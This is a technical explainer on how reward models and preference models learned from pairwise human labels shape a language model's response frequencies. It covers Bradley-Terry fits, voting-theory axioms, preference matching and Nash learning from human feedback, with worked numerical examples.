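So far, each response has had its own score, which can be set independently of the others. In that case, if everyone ranks a above b, a gets the higher score. Anyone who picks b over some third response would also pick a over it, so a has the higher average win rate. A real reward model has to compute scores from features of the text, and it may not score a above b even when everyone prefers a.

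Suppose a reward depends only on length and accuracy, with one weight for each. Two-thirds of evaluators like long answers and one-third like short ones. All of them prefer the more accurate of two equally long answers, but length decides whenever it differs. The dataset contains two kinds of pair. In one, the first answer is a unit longer and a unit less accurate. In the other, it is two units longer and a unit more accurate. The first answer wins two-thirds of the time in both, so the fitted gap is ln 2, or 0.69, in both:

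w_length − w_accuracy = 0.69

2 · w_length + w_accuracy = 0.69.

The solution is a weight of 0.46 on length and −0.23 on accuracy. The reward model predicts both kinds of pair perfectly, but its weight on accuracy is negative even though every evaluator values accuracy. The weight would turn positive if more than about 9% of the comparisons were between responses of equal length that differ by one unit of accuracy. The sign of the weight therefore depends on which pairs the developer chooses.

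Theorists describe such failures with two axioms from the study of voting. A reward satisfies Pareto optimality if it scores a above b whenever every evaluator prefers a. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency if it scores a above b whenever a majority prefers a, as long as the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Putting B first in the birthday example violates only the second axiom. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that fitting a linear reward (a weighted sum of features) can violate both axioms for a broad class of losses that includes the Bradley-Terry loss. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), their construction uses two candidates that differ by a vanishingly small amount. Everyone prefers the same one, but the difference is so small that it barely affects the loss, and the other comparisons push the weights toward favoring the other candidate.

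Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible models. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. It treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a failure means that a less helpful and more toxic response gets the higher reward. These are worst cases, constructed to make a model of a given size fail, and they don't show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes on ordinary text.

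The same work finds that linear rewards regain Pareto optimality under an idealised sampling distribution, in which the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that pairwise majority consistency still fails when the directions are balanced. This isn't surprising, since a Borda ranking can overrule a majority even when each response has its own score.

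Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a set of preferences is from any that a linear reward could express. They add a correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms, dropping some majority preferences where these form a cycle. New responses have no correction, so a developer can deploy only the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also penalize each comparison that the linear part gets wrong. On a real dataset that records each annotator's labels, the resulting reward broke 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit, so most of the violations remained.

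### Candidates that are too similar

The length and accuracy example went wrong because it lacked an informative comparison. The same thing can happen on a larger scale if a language model's responses all express similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, the labels can't show that people differ in this preference.

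To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses. Three were written to differ in values, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey: traditional to secular, and survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The answers of 21 language models to the same prompts in English clustered around secular, self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

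Drawing more samples from a model added little variety in the values expressed. At least one of four independent answers to a prompt expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and survival values 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, without naming any, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

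They also tested whether the extra variety made preferences easier to learn. GPT-4o labelled candidate responses to prompts from PRISM, each time favouring one of the four values, and the researchers trained Llama models on the labels. With independently sampled candidates, the trained models were barely better than the originals at expressing the chosen value, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With diversified candidates from a single model, the trained models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates but doesn't show that people would be happier with the trained models.

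Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree, whereas PRISM has one annotator per prompt.

Diversified sampling adds comparisons that the data lacked, but it also changes which other responses each score is averaged over. In the birthday example, asking for three different kinds of message might raise C's share from 10% to a third, and the reward model would switch from favoring A to favoring B. Annotators for Community Alignment also choose one response from four, so two responses that appeal to the same people can still split the votes, though a more varied set should make that less common.

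### Does a pairwise preference model avoid the problem?

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that an evaluator picks the first. It doesn't need one score per response, so it can represent 60%, 55% and 90% at the same time. Munos and colleagues show that, with unlimited labels and a perfectly flexible model, the best fit is the true probability for every pair that the data covers. Changing how often a pair appears changes the weight of its error, but this doesn't affect the best fit because the error is already zero. They then look for the Nash policy, one that no other policy beats more than half the time under this model.

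They acknowledge that the claim is only approximate in practice. If C makes up 80% of the samples and A and B 10% each, only 2% of comparisons are between A and B. With 1,000 labels, that is about 20 comparisons, which gives the observed win rate a standard error of 11 percentage points. A preference model could easily get the order of A and B wrong. More labels would correct this error, whereas a reward model fitted to the same data would still estimate A's chances at 21%.

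A real preference model also has to generalise from similar pairs to ones it hasn't seen. It may then apply patterns from the common pairs where they don't hold, much as the linear reward was wrong about accuracy. Its advantage over a reward model is likely to be greatest where there is the most data. Both kinds of model are extrapolating for responses that the starting model almost never gives.

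The argument also takes the true probabilities as fixed, but sampling can change them. It determines what evaluators read, and people judge responses by comparison with what they have read before. If a run of clumsy messages makes evaluators more impressed by polished ones, A's win rate against B might fall from 60% to 50%. The preference model has no input for what evaluators recently read, so it would learn the new rate from the labels. Hidden context can also change the probabilities, because the average over people changes if developers recruit different evaluators for a new batch.

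### Collecting labels as the policy changes

Developers often repeat the cycle, sampling new responses from the trained policy, collecting labels on them, and fitting a new reward model. For example, a policy might at first produce A and B a quarter of the time each and C half the time. The first reward model ranks B above A. Training with β = 0.5 changes the shares to roughly 22% for A, 68% for B and 11% for C. If the developer samples the next pairs from this policy, A's average win rate is 57% and B's is 52%, so the second reward model ranks A first.

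The first round of training removed most of the clumsy messages that had been raising B's score. Vote splitting can cause a similar reversal when evaluators choose among more than two responses, but this one happens with ordinary pairwise labels and evaluators whose preferences stay the same. A developer who saw it might wrongly conclude that users' preferences had changed, or that the first batch of labels was bad.

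Munos and colleagues conclude that a reward model has to be relearned from scratch in each round, while a preference model can be kept and extended with new data. The old labels are still useful for both. A record that an evaluator chose B over C is still true, and a developer who keeps the records can refit the scores with any weighting of the pairs. But a score of 2 from the first round doesn't mean the same as a score of 2 from the second, because the two are averages over different opponents. Pooling the labels from both rounds gives a third set of scores, which depends on how many labels each round contributed.

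Keeping old labels is safe only if evaluators would still make the same choices. A developer can check this by mixing some pairs from earlier rounds into each new batch. If A still beats B 60% of the time but their fitted scores have switched order, the sampling or the fit caused the switch. If the win rate has changed by more than chance would explain, the evaluators or their standards have changed, and a preference model trained on the old labels is also out of date.

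## What can pairwise labels say about how often each response should be given?

Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer response A to response B, and the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the reward model predicts every pair correctly. The developer still has to decide how often the policy should give each response. The policy could give A every time, 60% of the time, or half the time. The labels don't determine which to choose, because nobody asked the evaluators how often each response should be given.

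### The penalty sets the frequencies

For a given prompt, a policy's expected reward is

Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y),

which is linear in the policy's probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A adds the same amount of reward whether the policy gives A 1% of the time or 98%. If the first such move helps, so does every later one, so a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response is optimal. A policy that mixes responses can do equally well only if those responses tie for the highest score.

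Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a preference split 51 to 49 between two responses. Even if the reward model learns the split perfectly, a policy that maximises reward gives the response the majority prefers every time. More labels wouldn't change this, because the reward model is already accurate.

In ordinary RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this collapse. The penalised objective has an exact solution:

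π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The trained policy's odds of giving response A rather than response B equal the starting model's odds times r^(1/β), where r is the evaluators' odds of preferring A. If 60% of evaluators prefer A, r is 1.5. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With a β of 1, the policy's odds are 1.5, so it gives A 60% of the time. With a β of 0.1, its odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so it gives A 98% of the time. The table shows how often the trained policy gives A for other values.

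| β | Starting model gives A 20% of the time | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 55% | 83% |
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |

The labels are the same in every cell. The evaluators' preference can't be inferred from the policy's outputs either. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, a policy that gives A 60% of the time could come from a 60% majority for A and a β of 1, or from a 51% majority and a β of 0.1.

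Xiao and colleagues call the starting model's influence an algorithmic bias, because the trained policy inherits the tendencies of a model that has learned nothing from preferences. They show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early doesn't remove it either, because training still moves the policy toward the same target.

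### Matching the population's shares

An alternative is to give each response as often as people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is fairer and leads to better decisions. For example, a restaurant chain that asks a chatbot whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

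Their method, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with the negative logarithm of the policy's own probability, so that training maximises

E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)].

The average of the added term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The best policy gives each response a share proportional to e^r, which is the share Luce's rule predicts if people choose from a menu of every possible response. In the example, A gets 60% and B gets 40%, regardless of the starting model. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from less important additions, no other penalty on a response's probability makes the best policy match Luce's rule.

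Because e^r is always positive, every possible string of text gets some share, and almost all strings are gibberish. Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict preference matching to responses that resemble natural language. They measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the shares implied by the reward model. For Llama 2 7B, it was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with preference matching. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, it was 1.16 and 0.68. These results compare the policy only with the reward model, so they don't show that its answers match what people want.

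*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same target without a separate reward model. In one test, simulated evaluators' choices implied shares of 60%, 30% and 10% for three responses. With a very small penalty, DPO gave only the most popular response, while the new method recovered all three shares. With a larger penalty, ordinary training can distort shares that are already right. If the starting model gives the three responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, training with a penalty weight (β) of 1 changes the shares to 78%, 20% and 2%, because it applies the same preference a second time. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can improve the policy on prompts where its shares are wrong without disturbing it on prompts where they are right.

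They also sampled 25 responses to each prompt in a public dataset of conversations. The proportion of distinct two-word sequences was 0.29 with DPO, and 0.33 and 0.35 with the two versions of their method. This is a modest gain in variety, and the test did not compare the responses with any population's preferences.

### Do choice probabilities describe wanted frequencies?

Under preference matching, if evaluators have a 60% chance of choosing A, the model should give A 60% of the time. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) describe an assumption that would justify this. The assumption is that each evaluator has an implicit probability distribution p* over responses, and that her choices follow Luce's rule with these probabilities as the values. Fitting a reward model r then estimates p*, because e^r becomes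 proportional to p*. The developer could use this estimate as the policy and skip reinforcement learning.

Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may not choose this way and that p* may not be a good policy. If an evaluator picks the correct answer to a sum over a wrong one 95% of the time, the other 5% of her choices are probably mistakes. A policy that matched her choices would give her the wrong answer 5% of the time, even though she doesn't want it.

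Pooling labels from different evaluators can also produce a policy that suits none of them. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, comparing cups at random temperatures. They fitted a model to the combined labels without recording who gave each one. The resulting policy served lukewarm coffee, which neither person enjoys.

A simpler case shows that the problem lies in the labels, not the fitting. Suppose half of a café's customers rank hot coffee first, lukewarm second and iced last, and the other half rank them in reverse. At a second café, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50 to 50 at both cafés, but lukewarm coffee is nobody's favourite at the first and a third of customers' favourite at the second. A method that uses only the pairwise labels therefore can't match the share of customers who favour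 each drink at both cafés. Preference matching would serve lukewarm coffee a third of the time at each. Recording who gave each label, or asking people to choose among all three drinks, would reveal the difference.

The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues combined labels from two simulated annotators, one that favoured short sentences and one that favoured long ones. The resulting model produced medium-length sentences much more often than a model trained on either annotator's labels alone. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model produced both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers' preferences without knowing who gave which label, but the same technique failed on the sentences.

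### Counting the same answer many times

Matching also depends on what counts as one response. Xu and colleagues analyse inclusive learning, a method meant to reflect the variety of preferences in a population. The method treats the policy's probabilities as the values in Luce's rule. To predict the choices of their population, which has two types of people split 60% to 40%, the policy's probability for each message of the majority's kind has to be 1.5 times its probability for each message of the minority's kind.

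If there are 10 messages of the majority's kind and N of the minority's, the majority's kind gets a total share of

(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + N) = 15 / (15 + N).

That is 60% when N is 10, but 13% when N is 100. The extra messages may be rewordings of the original ten, and evaluators who see one message of each kind still prefer the majority's 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express can be written in far more ways than one that takes ten.

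Preference matching and the method from Hu et al. have the same weakness, because they also assign a share to each response separately. Restricting the policy to natural language removes gibberish but not rewordings.

The ordinary penalty protects against this. Suppose the starting model gives each kind of message half the time, however many rewordings each kind has. Training with a β of 1 multiplies the probability of every message of the majority's kind by the same factor, so that kind ends up with 60% whether N is 10 or 100. (Inclusive learning includes a penalty too, but the labels outweigh it as the dataset grows.) So the starting model's influence, which Xiao and colleagues want to remove, also keeps the number of rewordings from affecting the result. Without it, a developer needs another way to decide which responses are the same.

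### When repetition changes the value

In all these examples, an evaluator values a response the same no matter how often the policy gives it. This isn't true of an evaluator with a distribution-dependent preference, such as a taste for variety.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke every day. It can tell either a pun, with a quality of 1, or a riddle, with a quality of 0.8. Each joke's value to her is its quality minus the share of days on which the chatbot tells it.

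| Pun's share | Value of the pun | Value of the riddle | Joke the labels favour | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | Pun | 0.400 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | Pun | 0.405 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither | 0.400 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.80 | Riddle | 0 |

The developer first collects labels while the chatbot tells the two jokes equally often, and they accurately show that the user then prefers the pun. Training to maximise the fitted reward produces a chatbot that tells only the pun, and her satisfaction falls from 0.4 to zero. New labels, also accurate, show that she now prefers the riddle. If the developer trains only on these, the chatbot tells only the riddle, and her satisfaction falls to −0.2.

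A developer who made small adjustments after each batch would end up with the pun at 60%, where the labels balance. But the user's average satisfaction is highest with the pun at 55%. At the balance point, telling the riddle slightly more often makes the pun fresher, which improves 60% of her days, and makes the riddle staler, which worsens only 40% of them. Pairwise labels compare today's pun with today's riddle, so they leave out how telling one joke changes the value of all the others.

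The loss here is only 0.005, but it can be much larger. Suppose the alternative to the pun is a plain reply that is always worth zero. The pun is worth more than the plain reply unless the chatbot tells it every day, so the labels favour the pun until its rate reaches 100%, when she gets no satisfaction. Telling it every other day would give her an average satisfaction of 0.25.

The labels lead to the best policy in some cases. If the value of a joke is its quality minus the logarithm of its share of the jokes told, her satisfaction, measured by the average value, peaks when all the jokes have equal value. Preference matching maximises this same average, so labels collected while the jokes are told equally often would lead to the right mix. But those labels don't show whether repetition bothers her in this way, or at all.

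### Comparing groups of responses

The joke example also assumes that the evaluator knows how often she will hear each joke. A paid evaluator who sees one response from each of two policies does not know this. Suppose one chatbot always tells the pun, and another tells the pun 60% of the time and a riddle otherwise. In 60% of comparisons, she sees the same pun twice. In the rest, she sees the pun and the riddle, and if she thinks the pun is slightly better, her label counts against the more varied chatbot.

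The difference is easier to see with more samples. Two samples from the varied chatbot are the same joke 52% of the time, four are all the same 16% of the time, and eight only 2%.

If someone asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 5, but a model that nearly always gives 7 has failed. Similarly, a hundred pictures of software engineers that are nearly all of men reflect a stereotype, even though a single picture of a male engineer is unobjectionable. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore train on comparisons between groups of responses to the same prompt in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*.

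To train a model to generate random numbers, the researchers built about 3,000 pairs of groups of numbers. In each pair, the preferred group was spread evenly over a range and the rejected group wasn't. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B model on these pairs and measured the entropy of its answers to 100 new prompts. They also trained models to write stories in more varied genres and to generate images with less gender and racial bias. They report that comparing groups improved variety and reduced bias more than comparing single responses did. The random-number experiment shows that a model can learn from such comparisons, but it doesn't show how reliably people can judge variety, because the researchers constructed the labels.

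Their version of DPO also uses only part of the information in a group. It scores a group by averaging the implicit scores that DPO gives its members, and adds nothing for variety. Suppose evaluators prefer a pun and a riddle to two puns, and also to two riddles. If both comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives both kinds of joke the same score, so the policy produces each kind as often as it did before DPO training.

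If the starting model tells the pun 80% of the time and the rejected groups are repeats drawn from that model, repeated puns outnumber repeated riddles by 16 to 1. With a β of 1, the best fit would make the policy tell the riddle 98% of the time, even though the preferred group in every label was an even mix. Wang and colleagues add a term that raises the probability of the responses in preferred groups, which should limit this overshoot.

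Training on groups of responses doesn't necessarily capture a preference for variety. In *GroupDPO* (2026), training on several good and bad responses per prompt worked better than training on a single pair, with gains levelling off at around eight responses. But these groups only add more comparisons between good and bad responses. Evaluators can express a preference for variety only if they judge the group as a whole.

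### Training on several rewards

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) still scores one response at a time, but with several reward functions. These might represent different users, or different guesses about what one user wants. At each training step, the policy produces n responses, and only the highest score under each reward function counts. The objective is the average of these highest scores, weighted by the probability of each reward function.

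Once some response satisfies a reward, another of the same kind adds nothing, so the policy gains by covering other rewards. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user wants a short answer and a 40% chance that she wants a long one, and each answer is worth 1 to a user who wants it and 0 otherwise. If the policy gives a short answer with probability p, the objective for two samples is

0.6 · (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.4 · (1 − p²),

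which is highest when p is 0.6. GX-Chen and colleagues derive a general formula for cases where each reward has a different best response. The table applies it to two examples.

| Samples per prompt | Best shares for rewards weighted 60/40 | Best shares for rewards weighted 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 60%, 40% | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| 4 | 53%, 47% | 51%, 38%, 11% |
| 8 | 51%, 49% | 41%, 35%, 24% |

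With one sample, the objective is expected reward, so the best policy always gives the same response. With more samples, the best policy varies its responses, but their frequencies match the population's shares only in special cases, such as two rewards with two samples. The right frequencies therefore depend on how many samples the user will see.

This objective handles rewordings better than preference matching. If a reward gives 1 to every short answer, only the total probability of short answers matters, however many ways there are to write one. The objective also gives no credit for responses that are bad under every reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus leaves some probability on all responses, including terrible ones, and that a diversity bonus can rank a varied but poor policy above a better one.

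In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to produce sequences of integers under two exactly opposite rewards. Ordinary training made no progress because the rewards cancelled out. With the new method, the model learned to produce some sequences that satisfied one reward and some that satisfied the other. In another experiment, they trained a model on mathematics problems with four rewards, each requiring a correct answer in a different length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long, while the new method produced answers in all four ranges without losing accuracy.

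Another experiment tested uncertainty about the reward itself. Each mathematics problem came with eight judges. Six, three or only one of them had the correct answer, and the model didn't know which ones. The new method coped better with wrong judges than ordinary training did, and it also did better than methods that lower a response's reward when judges disagree.

The researchers specified the rewards in all these experiments. A developer who has only anonymous pairwise labels would first have to work out which rewards people hold and how common each one is. The two cafés have identical labels even though their customers' favourites differ, so this method would also need more information than the labels provide.

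### When one answer is enough

A developer might want a stochastic policy because people's preferences differ, because a single person wants variety, or because the developer is unsure of the reward. These reasons are easy to confuse because they all lead to more varied outputs, but each justifies different response frequencies.

When users disagree, giving each response as often as users prefer it can satisfy fewer of them than always giving the most popular one. If 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and each user gets one response, always giving A satisfies 60% of them. Giving A 60% of the time and B the rest satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching preferences this way therefore needs another justification, such as fairness to the minority, who would otherwise never get the response they want. A chatbot that can find out what each user wants can do better than either policy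 without any randomness.

When one person wants variety, a chatbot without memory can provide some by choosing at random. A chatbot that has yesterday's joke in its prompt can do better by telling the other joke today, since a random choice would sometimes repeat the first. A reward model can learn this from pairwise labels if evaluators see the earlier jokes as part of the prompt. Memory of one conversation doesn't help when the outputs go to different people, as with the pictures of software engineers, because the preference is about the whole collection, which no single user sees.

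Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself justify randomness. If a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and a 40% chance of the reverse, A has the higher expected reward, and giving A every time is best. Randomness starts to help when the user can see several attempts, or when the developer wants to learn from people's reactions to both responses. GX-Chen and colleagues add that a varied policy may be easier to adapt to individual users later. (Mixing responses can also be the best policy when majority preferences form a cycle, because every single response then loses to some other.)

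For many prompts, none of these reasons applies. A user who asks for the boiling point of ethanol or the dose of a medicine should get the best answer every time, even if some evaluators chose a worse one. However, if the score is wrong, always giving the highest-scoring response means every user gets the same mistake.

Even a user who wants variety may not need a stochastic policy. If she asks for ten story ideas in one message, the whole list is a single response. An evaluator can compare two such lists and see which is more varied, and an ordinary reward model can learn from the evaluator's labels to score lists for variety.

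## Does comparing policies instead of scoring responses solve the problem?

A pairwise preference model can represent win rates that no set of scores fits, such as those in the birthday example. But it doesn't give each response a number that training could maximise. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to RLHF, doesn't need such a number because it compares whole policies.

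### A contest between two policies

Let P(y ≻ y′ | x) be the preference model's probability that an evaluator chooses y over y′ for prompt x. To compare two policies on a prompt, draw one response from each and average over all the possible draws:

P(π ≻ π′ | x) = Σ π(y|x) · π′(y′|x) · P(y ≻ y′ | x).

Munos and colleagues treat this as a game. One player chooses π to make the average as high as possible, and the other chooses π′ to make it as low as possible. The Nash policy is the π whose lowest average against any π′ is highest.

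Neither player can guarantee more than 50%, because the opponent can always choose the same policy. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that some policy guarantees 50%. The theorem applies because the average is linear in each player's probabilities, and it doesn't require the preferences to be transitive or to fit the Bradley-Terry model.

If one response beats all the others, the Nash policy gives it every time. In the birthday example, A beats both B and C, so the Nash policy always gives A, whereas the response the reward model scored highest depended on how common C was in the data.

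If majority preferences form a cycle, every response loses to some other, and the Nash policy has to choose randomly among several responses. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three types of people and three responses. Type 1 always prefers B to A, type 2 always prefers A to C, and type 3 always prefers C to B. Each type has no preference in the other two pairs and chooses at random. If the types are equally common, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each two-thirds of the time, and the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time.

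Now suppose type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each. The Nash policy then gives A and B with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each, and C with probability 1/3 − ε. A reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs scores A highest if ε is positive and B highest if ε is negative.

| ε | Type 1 | Types 2 and 3, each | Nash policy (A, B, C) | Policy that maximises reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
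| −0.03 | 36% | 32% | 32%, 32%, 36% | Always B |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | Any (all scores tie) |
| 0.03 | 30% | 35% | 35%, 35%, 30% | Always A |
| 0.3 | 3% | 48% | 48%, 48%, 3% | Always A |

The Nash policy changes gradually as the population changes, while the reward-maximising policy jumps from B to A. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes that change less abrupt. If the starting model gives the three responses equally often and the penalty constant β is 0.1, the resulting policy at ε = 0.03 gives A 44% of the time, B 24% and C 32%.

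Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects the diversity of preferences better, because each type favours one of the three responses. That looks right when the types are about equally common, but not in the last row of the table. Type 1 is only 3% of the population there, yet B, the only response its members ever prefer to another, appears 48% of the time. Type 3 is 48% of the population, but the response it favours, C, appears 3% of the time. In a three-way cycle, the Nash policy gives each response in proportion to the winning margin between the other two. With few people of type 1, A and B are almost tied, so C becomes rare. The Nash probabilities prevent any opponent from winning more than half the time, and they needn't match how many people favour each response.

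### Reaching the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues also charge each player a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from the starting model. They prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(P(y ≻ π | x)/τ).

The solution to ordinary RLHF has the same form, but it uses a fixed score where this one uses P(y ≻ π | x), the response's win rate against the policy itself. This win rate changes whenever the policy does, so a developer can't calculate it once and train towards it.

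Training a policy against itself can therefore cycle. Suppose the three types are equally common and the policy currently gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this mix, B wins 57% of the time, A 50% and C 43%, so training raises B's share and lowers C's. Once B is common, C wins more often, and once C is common, A does. Some older methods deal with this by averaging all past policies, but for language models that would mean storing many large models.

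The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, works in three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the starting model by multiplying π(y|x)^(1−ητ) by π_ref(y|x)^(ητ) and rescaling, where η is the step size.
2. Find each response's win rate against the blend.
3. Multiply each response's probability in the blend by e^(η × win rate) and rescale.

Blending pulls the policy back towards the starting model at every step, which damps the circling. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). The latest policy converges, so there is no need to average past ones. But the bound is loose, and with a τ of 0.1 it guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps. The proof also assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every response, which is impossible for a language model.

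The version for language models samples one response from the current policy and another from an approximate blend, built one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first response's reward is the preference model's probability that it beats the second. Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries, with PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge.

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against an RLHF policy |
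|---|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 1 (the starting model) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

They say the comparison with RLHF isn't fair because the learned reward and preference models may differ in quality, and that they only meant to show that the method can be implemented. The last row is odd because the policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it less often than the other policies did. It may have exploited errors in the preference model that the judge didn't share, or training may not have come close to the optimum.

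### The same rule in voting theory

Voting theorists described the same solution, called a maximal lottery, decades earlier. It assigns each candidate a probability of winning, chosen so that, on average, a majority of voters never favours a different set of probabilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the maximal lottery is the Nash policy if evaluators who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

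The paper also tests the effect of adding a third option. Two of five voters prefer red to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red. When green becomes available, the first two rank it between red and blue, and the other three rank it last. Blue still beats red by three votes to two, and it beats green by the same margin. But red now wins seven of the ten votes in its two contests, while blue wins six, so red has the higher Borda count.

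The researchers trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 synthetic labels drawn from these preferences. The reward-trained policy nearly always answered blue when there were two colours and red when there were three. A policy trained towards the maximal lottery answered blue in both cases. The experiment demonstrates the theory in a very simple setting, with one question and one-word answers. The reward-trained policy had no penalty to keep it near its starting point. The other policy was trained using win rates taken directly from the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well a learned preference model would do.

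*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* presents this result as evidence that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. But another example in the paper shows that this claim needs qualifying. Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green. Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so the lottery picks each colour a third of the time. If green is removed, Ana and Bob still prefer red to blue, so the lottery always picks red. Blue's probability falls from a third to zero, although nobody's ranking of red and blue has changed.

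Removing an option that the lottery never picks doesn't cause this problem, because if no opponent could beat the policy before, none can beat it with fewer responses to choose from. Removing an option that the lottery does pick can change the odds between the others. The theorem by Brandl and Brandt (2020) that *Jackpot!* cites is about how a group ranks lotteries against one another. Two of the three voters prefer red to blue whether or not green is available, so that comparison satisfies independence even though the winning lottery doesn't.

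Near-copies are less of a problem. If a second shade of green is added and every voter considers it equal to the first, the two greens split green's original third, and red and blue keep a third each. Under preference matching, each rewording would get its own share.

Luce's rule and voting theory use the name IIA for different conditions. Luce's condition is about the odds with which people choose between two options when others are present. The voting condition takes people's rankings as given and restricts how a method may combine them. If seeing green made Ana prefer blue to red, her ranking would have changed, so even a voting rule that satisfied the voting condition could change its result. The appendix to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* points out an apparent contradiction between Xu and colleagues, who say that RLHF assumes IIA, and *Jackpot!*, which says that RLHF violates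 it. Both are right, because Xu and colleagues mean Luce's condition and *Jackpot!* means the voting condition.

### How likely are cycles?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can put every pair of responses in the order the majority prefers if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The scores only have to get the order right, which is a weaker requirement than the Bradley-Terry model's.

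With three responses, cycles are uncommon. If three people each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of people who held each of the six possible rankings and found cycles in about 6% of cases. But ten responses contain 120 different sets of three, and a cycle in any of them rules out a consistent set of scores. Even with only three evaluators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

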